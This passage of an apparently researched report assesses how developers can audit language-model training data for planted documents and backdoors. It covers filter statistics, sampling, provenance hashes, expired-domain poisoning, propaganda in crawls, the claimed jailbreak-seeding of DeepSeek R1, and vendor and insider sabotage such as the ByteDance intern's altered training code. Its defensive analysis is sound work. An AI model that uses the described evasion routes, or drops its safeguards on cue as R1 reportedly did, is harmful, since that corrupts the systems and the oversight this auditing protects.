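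More seriously, the calculation treats the filter's decisions as independent, as if each planted document had its own 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or hardly any. An attacker who can test documents against a copy of the filter may need to plant only 250. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret, which conflicts with the open publication that lets outsiders check a project like Olmo.

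An attacker without such a copy might submit a large number of documents in the hope that some get past the filter, but the many that it catches would be easy to notice. If someone submitted 250,000 documents to the 10-billion-document corpus and the filter caught 99.9% of them, it would flag nearly 250,000 planted documents along with 10 million harmless ones, so about one in 41 flagged documents would be planted. An auditor who read 120 flagged documents at random, little more than a day's work, would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted document. At least against this kind of attacker, reading a small sample of what the filter rejects is therefore much more informative than reading a sample of what it accepts.

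### Letting machines read

A language model can also read the whole corpus, and the price of doing so has fallen a great deal. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model for routine work, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). The other prices below are for batch processing, which costs half the standard rate, and come from OpenAI's *Pricing* and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*.

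| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, batch | $0.025 | $375,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, standard | $0.10 | $1.5 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, batch | $2.00 | $30 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, batch | $5.00 | $75 million |

The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because the auditor has to send instructions with each document and providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. A one-word verdict would add very little, but 300 tokens of reasoning per document from Gemini 4 Carbon would add $30 million.

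A developer that runs its own model can do the work for less. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the American company Essential AI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label a corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. This took 512 chips about a week, or some 90,000 chip-hours. The labels covered subject, page type, difficulty and quality, not planted content, but they show that machine reading on this scale is routine engineering. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads and about 6 for each token it trains on. A reviewer one-hundredth the size of the model in training would therefore add about a third of one percent to the computation needed for training.

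So the first premise fails once machines do the reading. But an AI reviewer is still a filter, and the base rate affects it in the same way. Developers can reduce this problem by reviewing in stages. Suppose GPT-6 Luna reads everything with the error rates assumed above and flags 10 million documents, which GPT-6 Astra then rereads for about $75,000. If Astra has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of Luna's, 10,000 harmless documents and 245 planted ones remain flagged. A person could read those in less than five months.

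That would be an affordable way to audit a corpus too large for any group of people to read, but the two models' mistakes would not be independent. Both would often flag the same harmless pages, such as a manual for testing computer security, and the second model would never check a planted document that the first had missed. The 99% figure is also an assumption, because a developer can measure it only for known attacks.

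### Deleting without reading

A developer who only wants a clean dataset can delete every flagged document without determining which ones are planted. The 10 million harmless documents that the filter flags are 0.1% of the corpus, and developers routinely discard far more than that. DCLM-baseline, a widely used web dataset described in *Essential-Web v1.0*, contains only the top-scoring 10% of the documents that remained after deduplication and rule-based filtering.

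Deleting flagged documents answers most of the fourth premise. In the example, it would leave two or three planted documents, and the attack by Souly and colleagues failed with as many as 100. Deletion also lets the developer use a stricter filter. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents would be useless for choosing which documents people should read, but losing 2% of the text may be acceptable.

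Banerjee and Aarne object that realistic filters, even fairly good ones, reject so much harmless data that the model would become less capable. Whether they are right depends on which documents the filter rejects. Losing a random 0.1% of the web would make no noticeable difference, but a filter's mistakes fall mostly on text that resembles planted content. A filter for harmful computer commands, for example, may remove much of the best writing on system administration and security, which would make the model worse at those subjects. A developer can check for this by counting the rejected documents by topic, without reading them.

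Deleting all the rejected documents without reading them also destroys evidence. The developer would never learn that somebody had attacked the dataset, or which website or vendor the documents came from, and might keep buying from the same vendor. Storing the rejected documents and reading a few hundred of them takes little money or effort.

### Looking where planting is easy

Nearly all the documents in a simple random sample are ones that an attacker would have found hard to reach. If all 1,971 Poison Fountain documents were in the 10-billion-document corpus, a random sample of 322 from the whole corpus would have a 1-in-16,000 chance of including any of them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* instead sampled 322 documents from Poison Fountain itself and found that 219 were defective.

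An auditor rarely has such an obvious suspect, but can often say where planting would be easy. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. If the same proportion held in the final corpus, 340 million documents would have comment sections. An auditor who believed that all 250 planted documents were among these would need a sample of about 4 million instead of 120 million, and would have to read only the comments. If only half of the planted documents were among them, the sample would double to 8 million, a fifteenth of the 120 million.

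The saving depends on a guess about where the attacker will plant items, and the attacker may in turn be guessing where the auditor will read. If the auditor reads a fraction f of a source, the chance of catching at least one of k items planted there is about 1 − exp(−kf), so an attacker who can get into two sources equally easily will choose the one with the lower f. The auditor should therefore read equally accessible sources at equal rates, and read a source more heavily the easier it is to add material to it. Every source still needs some sampling, because one that nobody checks becomes attractive however hard it is to reach. Keeping the rates secret also helps.

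The sampling rate should rise with potential harm as well as ease of access. A planted document does more harm in a small post-training dataset than among billions of web pages, and more if the developer repeats it seven times in the training mix. Both considerations favour having people read post-training data and machines check most of the web.

### China's sampling rule

China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) gives minimum sample sizes and pass rates for checking training data. It took effect in November 2025 and applies mainly to services that can influence public opinion. In its reference method, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, checks at least 10%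 of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

A sample of 4,000 items is sensible for the content that the standard targets. The dataset fails if more than 160 of the sampled items are bad. If 5% of the whole dataset is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad items and the dataset will almost certainly fail. If 3% is bad, it will almost certainly pass. The size of the dataset makes no difference, because the test estimates the proportion of items that are bad.

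If 250 of 10 billion documents are planted, the same sample of 4,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of including any of them. Even if the reader recognised one, the dataset could still pass with 159 other failures. If the sample contained no bad items, it would show, at 95% confidence, only that planted documents make up no more than 0.075% of the dataset, or 7.5 million documents.

The software check samples a tenth of the corpus, or a billion documents. About 25 of those are planted, so the sample is easily large enough to include some, but the corpus can still pass with 20 million failures in the sample. The software may also miss the planted documents because the standard directs it to check for 31 listed risks, including incitement to subversion, obscenity, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy, and a trigger phrase followed by gibberish doesn't clearly fall under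 any of them.

The standard also requires developers to take a random sample from each website, vendor or open dataset before and after collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A vendor whose data is 1% planted would therefore pass.

The standard's rules are much stricter for annotated data, the examples and labels that people or programs prepare for training. People must sample every batch of ordinary annotations separately and redo the whole batch if they find inaccurate content. Separate sampling matters because a sample of 4,000 drawn from 10 billion web documents and Olmo's 2.25 million example answers together would contain, on average, less than one example answer. For annotations meant to make the model safer, at least one reviewer must approve every item, and nobody may both annotate and review within the same task. Reviewing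 every item is feasible for these annotations because the dataset is far smaller than a web corpus.

According to a note in the English translation, the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage, so it would be unfair to fault its sample size for missing an attack. The translators are also unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures. A separate clause on backdoors requires developers to inspect the trained model regularly and deal promptly with any they find.

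## Records of where data came from, and where they break

An auditor must know each document's source to read risky sources more closely than safe ones. A provenance record can support three separate claims: that an item came from a particular source (origin), that nobody has changed it since (integrity), and that the source deserves trust. Careful bookkeeping can usually establish origin, and cryptography can verify integrity almost completely. Record-keeping cannot establish that a source deserves trust, because that is a judgement about people.

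### A true record of an untrustworthy source

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish huge amounts of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A developer who takes one of these pages from Common Crawl can have a complete and accurate record of the address it came from and the date it was collected, and a matching hash can confirm that the stored copy is unchanged. The record can be correct even though the text is propaganda whose publishers, in the lab's judgement, almost certainly want to influence language models.

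The lab also tested whether a model had been trained on such text. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, and checked whether the model continued with the rest.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Meta's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most of the articles are newer than the model's data |
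| An article by the Russian state outlet RT about "biolabs" | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| A site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on sites of the pro-Chinese network Glassbridge | Empty pages, because a script loads the text | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, of a kind that Glassbridge sites carry | Full text | Reproduced almost word for word |

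A model that can reproduce a long text very probably trained on it, but may have learned it from another copy. Press releases appear on many sites at once. A failure to reproduce the text is harder to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. None of these tests measured the opinions expressed in the model's answers, so DFRLab goes beyond its evidence when it predicts that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models' answers.

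A developer who distrusts the network can still use the record of origin to remove its pages with a simple rule, as long as somebody has identified the addresses.

### How a signed list of hashes works

To protect a dataset's integrity, its publisher and each recipient go through six steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file and writes one line per file, with its name, size and hash.
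2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number. The result is a short signature that nobody without the key should be able to produce for that list.
3. The publisher releases the data, the list and the signature, and makes the matching public key known by a separate route.
4. The recipient checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a single character of the list.
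5. The recipient recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list.
6. The recipient looks for files that are missing from the list, which somebody must have added, and for lines without a file.

The signature matters because anyone who can replace a file on a download server can probably replace an unsigned list beside it. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the hashes for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo's final mix would take up about 124 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

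A publisher can also let outsiders check a single document without downloading the whole list. It hashes the document hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it signs. Since 2^32 is slightly more than 4 billion, proving that a document belongs to Olmo's mix would take 32 further hashes, or about one kilobyte.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the list. It doesn't show when, unless an independent party adds a timestamp, and anyone who steals the key can sign a false list. A dishonest publisher could also sign two different lists and send one to the auditor and the other to the developer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) suggests borrowing a solution from web security, where public logs record the certificates that identify websites. If publishers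 had to enter every list in a public log, anyone could notice a second list for the same dataset.

### What a log of transformations adds

A hash matches only while a file stays the same, and preparing training data changes nearly all of it, since text extraction alone alters every page. A log of transformations connects each version to the one before by recording, for every step, the hashes of the input and output files, the exact version and settings of the program, the time, and the account that ran it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that collects such records from common machine-learning software with little extra work.

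With the log and the stored input, an auditor can rerun a step and compare the hashes of the results. This works well for rule-based filters and exact deduplication. It usually fails where a model writes text, because models generate words partly at random. For those steps, the developer has to keep the model's output as well.

An auditor can also search for documents that appear in a processing step's output but not in its input. Filters and exact deduplication only remove documents, so every document hash in their output should also appear in their input. If one doesn't, somebody added or altered a document along the way. Olmo's last deduplication pass complicates this check because it cuts passages out of documents, which changes their hashes. The auditor would have to rerun that pass or confirm that each document's remaining text also appears in the original.

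Checking that each document matches one from the previous processing step can catch documents that an insider added between steps. A planted web page collected in the original crawl would still pass, because it has a matching document at every earlier step.

### Write-once storage and two-person approval

An employee who can edit the data may be able to edit the log too. Write-once storage prevents this by accepting new files but blocking anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting existing ones until a set date. If the developer stores each version of the data and the log this way, nobody can swap 250 documents after the checks have run and then erase the traces.

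The employee could still save a new file and direct the training program to it. Two-person approval is meant to stop this by requiring a second employee to agree before any change to the data, the filters or the training settings takes effect. It fails if the two work together, if the second approves changes without reviewing them, or if an outsider controls both accounts. Banerjee and Aarne, who recommend strict access controls and tamper-proof logs, imagine an attack in 2028 that begins with the stolen credentials of several pretraining engineers. Checking whether the training program used the approved files requires other methods.

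All of these protections start when the developer, or a careful publisher, first records the data. Much can go wrong before that.

### Datasets published as web addresses

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, publishers of some large datasets of captioned images release only a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can change what it delivers. Domain names also expire, and then anyone can buy them.

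Carlini and colleagues measured this weakness in ten datasets in 2022 and 2023. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M, which has about 400 million, or the larger COYO-700M. With 1,000 altered images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a fortieth of that share, they made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts and, in a second test, made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

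To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each and counted the requests. They delivered no images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They also looked for signs of earlier tampering. In one dataset, they found a single domain whose owner and images had both changed, and the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M. But about 183 million of its images had changed since its release, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the affected domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

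The remedy was to publish a hash of each image. By the time the researchers revised their paper, six of the ten datasets had done so, including LAION-400M, and the most popular download program had added an option to check the hashes. Hashes protect people only if they are checked. Two older face datasets already included hashes, though one added them only in a later version, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

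Strict checking also discards many harmless images. The researchers compared a 2018 copy of a 3.3-million-image dataset with the images at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The others had often changed merely because a website had resized or recompressed them. Requiring exact matches would therefore remove two-thirds of the original dataset. Looser hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture, would keep more of it, but an attacker can design an altered image to match them.

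Most developers of language models avoid this problem by downloading text that Common Crawl has already stored. But a stored copy preserves whatever was on the page when it was collected. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its text on a regular schedule, and these include any vandalism that editors haven't yet reverted. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that well-timed malicious edits could have got into the copies of 6.5% of English articles if nothing else had stopped them. In practice, limits on editing and bans would have stopped most of them. A hash recorded from a vandalised copy would still match that copy, so checking it wouldn't reveal the vandalism.

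The researchers suggested that Wikipedia hold back each copy for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism caught in time from 50% to 90%. Nothing comparable exists for the web as a whole, where most pages have no moderators and no earlier version that everyone agrees is clean.

### Missing and wrong documentation

Datasets also lose their history as people copy and repackage them. The best figures come from audits of licences, which set the terms for using a dataset. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 post-training datasets in 44 popular collections back to their makers. On GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing such data, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category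 of permitted use from the one the dataset's maker had chosen, often a more permissive one. A follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), still needed a category for datasets whose licences were too vague to tell whether companies could use them.

These audits weren't looking for planted content, and a dataset without a licence may contain none. But a licence is one of the few facts about a dataset that users have a legal reason to track. If records of licences are lost so often, records of who wrote the examples are probably lost at least as often. Mahari and colleagues reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from 72% to 30%, so much of the missing information still existed somewhere.

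More recent figures are no better. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million model pages on Hugging Face listed training datasets in the field provided. Many of these models are hobby projects, since fewer than 8% have received even one "like", and some developers may name their data elsewhere. In the same study, 35% of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that normally describes a dataset's contents.

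Wrong documentation can do more harm than missing documentation because it sends an auditor to the wrong people. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers wrote the text, although their methods sections contradicted this. An auditor who relied on the description would ask how the publisher recruited its writers, when they might need to find out who supplied or translated the original text.

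Researchers have begun to use AI to reconstruct missing records of where datasets came from. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that the evidence is usually scattered across papers, Hugging Face pages and blogs, and uses AI agents to read these and work out which datasets went into which others. This can reveal that several datasets share a source. But the agents depend on what publishers chose to write, and an attacker who publishes a dataset also writes its README and can lie in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds that a model asked to fill gaps in a record may invent a plausible answer.

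### Merged and deduplicated copies

Deduplication can destroy records of origin even when every program works correctly. Olmo's deduplication reduced 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion, removing about three for each one it kept. If a log includes only the address of the copy that was kept, an auditor can't tell where the other copies appeared. Suppose the developer later learns that a website is hostile and deletes everything with its address. Text from that site will remain in the dataset if the kept copy came from somewhere else. Recording every address for each text would solve this with little overhead.

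Copying also makes one source look like several. For datasets without a trusted original, Carlini and colleagues consider accepting an item only if many different websites carry it, so that an attacker would have to change them all. This works only if the sites are independent. The Pravda network runs many sites with a common purpose, and news agencies' articles appear in hundreds of places. If an auditor finds the same claim in four published datasets, all four may have taken it from the same web page in Common Crawl.

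Datasets built from larger ones often inherit their weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the billion-image datasets whole and instead used them to build smaller ones. Anyone who builds one has to carry over each item's hash and history, or later users will have nothing to check the items against. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* recommends that anyone who merges or relabels existing datasets disclose the full chain of sources.

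### Text from an unrecorded model

Synthetic text comes from a model and often also from a web page. When NVIDIA's model rephrased 2.1 trillion tokens of web text, the claims in each result came from a page and the wording from the model. A record that only labels such text "synthetic" omits both the page and the model.

*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic speech data, distinguishes how an item was made from how it later affected a model. It argues that if a developer discards the history of how an item was made, nobody can draw clear conclusions about its effect. The study's own dataset gives each item a permanent identifier and an unalterable record, but an audit still found gaps in the records from earlier sources.

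A useful record of model-written text would contain the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings and any source document. Developers need this partly because a model can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. If a model is later found to have a backdoor, every developer who used it will want to find and remove the text it wrote. Olmo's developers could do this for most of their example answers, because they named the two Chinese models that wrote them.

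Recording which model produced a piece of text is harder when the model runs on another company's servers. With a downloadable model, a developer can record a hash of the parameter file. A customer of a hosted model sees only a product name, and the company may replace the model behind that name without notice. The customer can save the output and its date, but has to rely on the company's records to learn which version produced it. Nobody has such records for the growing amount of machine-written text that crawlers collect from ordinary websites.

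### Pages with more than one author

A web address identifies a site, but strangers may have written part of the page. From a sample of 181,857 pages, Graf and colleagues estimate that inserted comments would get through both extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of crawled pages. In the sample, 3.4% of pages had comments, and about 4% of the insertions on those pages got through.

For pages with user comments, the record of origin is accurate but incomplete. An auditor may trust a local newspaper, but its comment section may contain text from people unknown to the newspaper. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs separate comments from the main text or leave them out, and that developers compare successive crawls of a page and give new user-written text extra scrutiny. Both measures use information about origin that extraction now discards, and neither requires a filter that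 can recognise planted content.

Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that those words didn't reach the plain text that developers extract. This is because a script loads each advertisement after the page opens. The Glassbridge articles didn't reach Common Crawl for much the same reason.

In the training experiments by Graf and colleagues, the larger models lost most of the planted preference during instruction tuning, and how much remained depended partly on the format of the planted text. One version had no question-and-answer labels, which made it harder for a filter to spot. With this version at the highest planted share, the smallest model still favoured the chosen company by 9 percentage points more than a clean model after tuning, while the two largest were within 0.3 points. With labelled text, the two largest kept a difference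 of one to three points. These results are encouraging, but even the largest model was small.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Graf and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues worked on their own copies. The best-known claim that somebody has poisoned a commercial model through public text concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A person using the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks (prompts that make chatbots ignore their restrictions) in public code repositories. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny's work, even when the model had no internet access. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repositories and called this a real case of data poisoning.

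Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator's evidence is the model's behaviour in chat. They present no training data, and DeepSeek hasn't published R1's. They also report no control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, though one would have been quick to run. R1 may just have been easy to jailbreak. Or it may have learned about Pliny from the many posts and articles that discuss these jailbreaks, in which case the repositories wouldn't need to have been in its training data. Figueroa and Pliny also point out that Dominick Romano, who hosts weekly online discussions about AI, had predicted a delay of about six months between publication and effect. That is roughly the usual interval between one model and the next, so his prediction does little to support their explanation.

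In a similar case from the same period, the technology news site The Stack reported that Pliny had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with instructions "seeded into the internet months ago". Pliny said the model found these instructions with its search tool while answering. The cause matters because text that a model reads during a search can change that one answer but doesn't alter the model.

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny successfully backdoored R1, but their only source is the post that Pliny co-wrote, so their statement is not independent evidence. DeepSeek could search its records to check whether the repositories were in R1's training data. To show that the repositories caused the behaviour, it would also need to compare R1 with a model trained on the same data without them.

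### Poison Fountain

The activists behind Poison Fountain, the project whose faulty documents were so easy to find by sampling, say openly that they want to damage AI systems because they regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project started in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links to its material in their pages so that crawlers will collect it. Much of the material is program code with deliberate errors.

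The attempt is well documented, but there is no record that it worked. Landymore reports no effect on any model and leaves open how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily remove the material. Seven months later, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* still described damage to models as a possibility. Halder and colleagues found that a fixed amount of corruption does less general harm in a larger dataset, which suggests that the project would need a great deal of text to make a large model noticeably worse. Creating a backdoor, which is a different aim, can take much less.

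Other activists had a more visible success that probably did not involve training. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI-written answer stating that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) traces this partly to members of an online forum who post false stories for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's tool uses other companies' models to summarise search results, so the false posts could affect its answer without being in any model's training data.

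Provenance records would help only partly against Poison Fountain. They would list the website that hosted each page, but many of those sites may be otherwise reputable, so a developer would have to trace the hidden links back to their common source. According to Landymore, an unnamed member told the news site The Register that people in the project work for major American AI companies. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but an employee of such a company might be able to alter its training data without going through the web.

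## Contractors, vendors and staff as a route for sabotage

People who work on training data can alter it directly, without waiting for a crawler to collect planted content. Contractors write and rate much of the post-training data that companies buy, and vendors and employees handle it before training. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks on public data and may underestimate insiders. They also say that poisoning post-training data generally requires inside access. But people can often get that access through an hourly job open to any qualified applicant.

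### The labour chain

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows one such worker, under the pseudonym Katya. She answered a recruiter's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor, an American company that sells training data. After an AI program interviewed her, Mercor required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions that a chatbot's users might ask, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and the results went to reviewers. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client".

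Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The best evidence on the size of single projects comes from *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article based on internal documents and interviews with contractors. One document shows that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors.

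Vendors have also moved toward more specialised workers. Fortune (2025) reports that Scale AI, an older vendor, began by using many people to label text and images, then gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. Some developers hire trainers themselves. One journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* spent six months at Elon Musk's xAI, where she corrected transcripts and did quality control.

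| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter or subcontractor | Applicants, or their own workers | Who joins a project |
| Data vendor | The client's instructions, workers' identities and all submitted work | The guidelines, who gets which task, and the batch the client receives |
| Individual worker | Their own tasks and guidelines, often without the client's name | Their own questions, answers, criteria and ratings |
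| Reviewer | Other workers' submissions | What passes and what goes back |
| Developer's data team | Finished batches, with whatever records the vendor supplies | What goes into the training set |
| Developer's training engineers | Stored data, training code and the model | What the model actually receives |

### Where responsibility falls between the parties

A worker who doesn't know the client or the purpose of a project is unlikely to recognise a malicious instruction. Suppose someone at a vendor adds a line to the guidelines telling raters to prefer answers that recommend a certain bank. Thousands of honest raters would follow it and reviewers would enforce it, so the raters would agree with each other and the developer would receive a batch with excellent quality scores. To catch the change, the developer would have to compare the guidelines workers received with the ones it approved,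 or have its own staff rate a sample using the originals.

The vendor knows who did each task, but the developer may receive only the finished work. If the developer later finds planted items, it needs the vendor's help to find everything else the same person wrote. If the vendor labeled every item with a permanent code for the worker who wrote it, the developer could find those items itself without learning anyone's name.

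A worker's ID code identifies an account, which may not correspond to one person. A background check covers only the person who signed up, who may later lend the account to someone else. One person may also run several accounts under borrowed identities, so that three votes on an item all come from that person. Only the vendor has the login records and payment details that could expose this, and it has a commercial reason not to find many fake workers among the experts it advertises.

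Each team may also assume that another has checked for planted content. A vendor's reviewers may look for lazy or machine-written answers, the developer's data team for formatting errors and low scores, and its security team for unauthorised logins. All three can do their jobs well without anyone checking whether the ratings favour a particular bank. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to scrutinise outside data more closely, and call for research on records that would let vendors prove who had handled it.

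### Careless workers and a self-described saboteur

404 Media found that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for submitting AI-written work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but there is no published count. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors 404 Media interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using AI this way and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

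Fortune (2023) reported that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were already using AI to do their labelling. This is carelessness or cheating rather than deliberate planting of malicious content, and working conditions probably contribute. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America union, American data workers complain of unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training.

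Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and said they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The account is a direct statement of intent to sabotage, but it is anonymous, and nobody has published the ratings or shown an effect on a model.

### Breaches at vendors

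In March 2026, hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software tool that connects programs to AI services. The altered tool collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran it. Mercor was one of the victims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the hackers may have obtained several AI companies' criteria for selecting and labelling data, as well as video interviews and identity documents from Mercor's contractors. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM, but not the larger claims of a hacking group that said it had the data.

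These accounts describe theft, not altered training data. But the stolen material could help a later attacker, who would know what reviewers look for and might be able to pose as a worker the vendor had already approved. Access keys can also let an intruder change files, not just copy them. A vendor that had recorded a hash of each batch before the break-in could show that the batches were unchanged afterwards. Without those hashes, it could say only that it had found no sign of tampering.

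In October, an attacker distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The same month, intruders reached datasets at Fireworks, which provides computing services for AI, and ran their own program on its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) also describes stolen data rather than planted data.

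### The ByteDance intern

The clearest case of sabotage by an insider comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), it alleged that Tian had tampered with a research team's model training in June and July out of anger at how the team allocated resources, but said its official projects were unaffected. Fortune (2024) reported unproven claims on Chinese social media that the damage was as high as $10 million.

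The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that a court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million, and that ByteDance has appealed. In an October 2026 podcast, Tian admitted using a program written with GPT to stop or stall another intern's training jobs about five times in ten days. He said he did it because that intern had been stopping other people's jobs.

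Former colleagues describe a much larger disruption in a document that three of them signed by name, with faults affecting two projects for four months. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) gives technical details from the document. According to this account, someone altered a shared copy of a language model that the first project depended on, and training recovered only when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy. Scripts also replaced files in PyTorch, the software used for training, then restored the files' original dates and permissions so that the faults looked accidental. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause until a team member found altered code by chance on 30 July. These remain one side's allegations, as 快科技 stresses.

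There is an admission of sabotage, but the two sides dispute its extent, and neither describes planted training data. The case still matters for a dataset audit because the altered code reportedly included the data loader, which takes examples from storage and passes them to the model. Someone who alters the loader can change what the model learns without touching the dataset, so every hash of the stored data would still match. Developers therefore need to record and check hashes of the training software as well, which would reveal an altered file even if someone had restored its date.

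Insiders can avoid checks in different ways depending on their seniority. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security rules or justify unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers work directly on the data and attract less attention.

### How vendors check their workers

Vendors and developers commonly check workers with hidden test questions that have known answers. These catch people who click at random but often miss someone who lies rarely. A rater who lies on a random 1% of items has a 60% chance of answering 50 test questions without lying. A rater who lies only about one bank will pass every test question that doesn't mention that bank.

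Another common check is to have several people rate each item and take the majority's choice. If three raters each err independently on 5% of items, the majority is wrong on 0.7% of them.

A simple majority gives every rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is, even when nobody knows the correct answers. It works in a loop:

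1. Take the majority's choice as a first guess at each correct answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probable answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest case, there are two equally likely answers, and a rater who is right with probability a, whichever answer is true, gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer. The self-described saboteur who spoke to Cox would be fairly easy to neutralise this way, as long as enough honest people had rated the same items.

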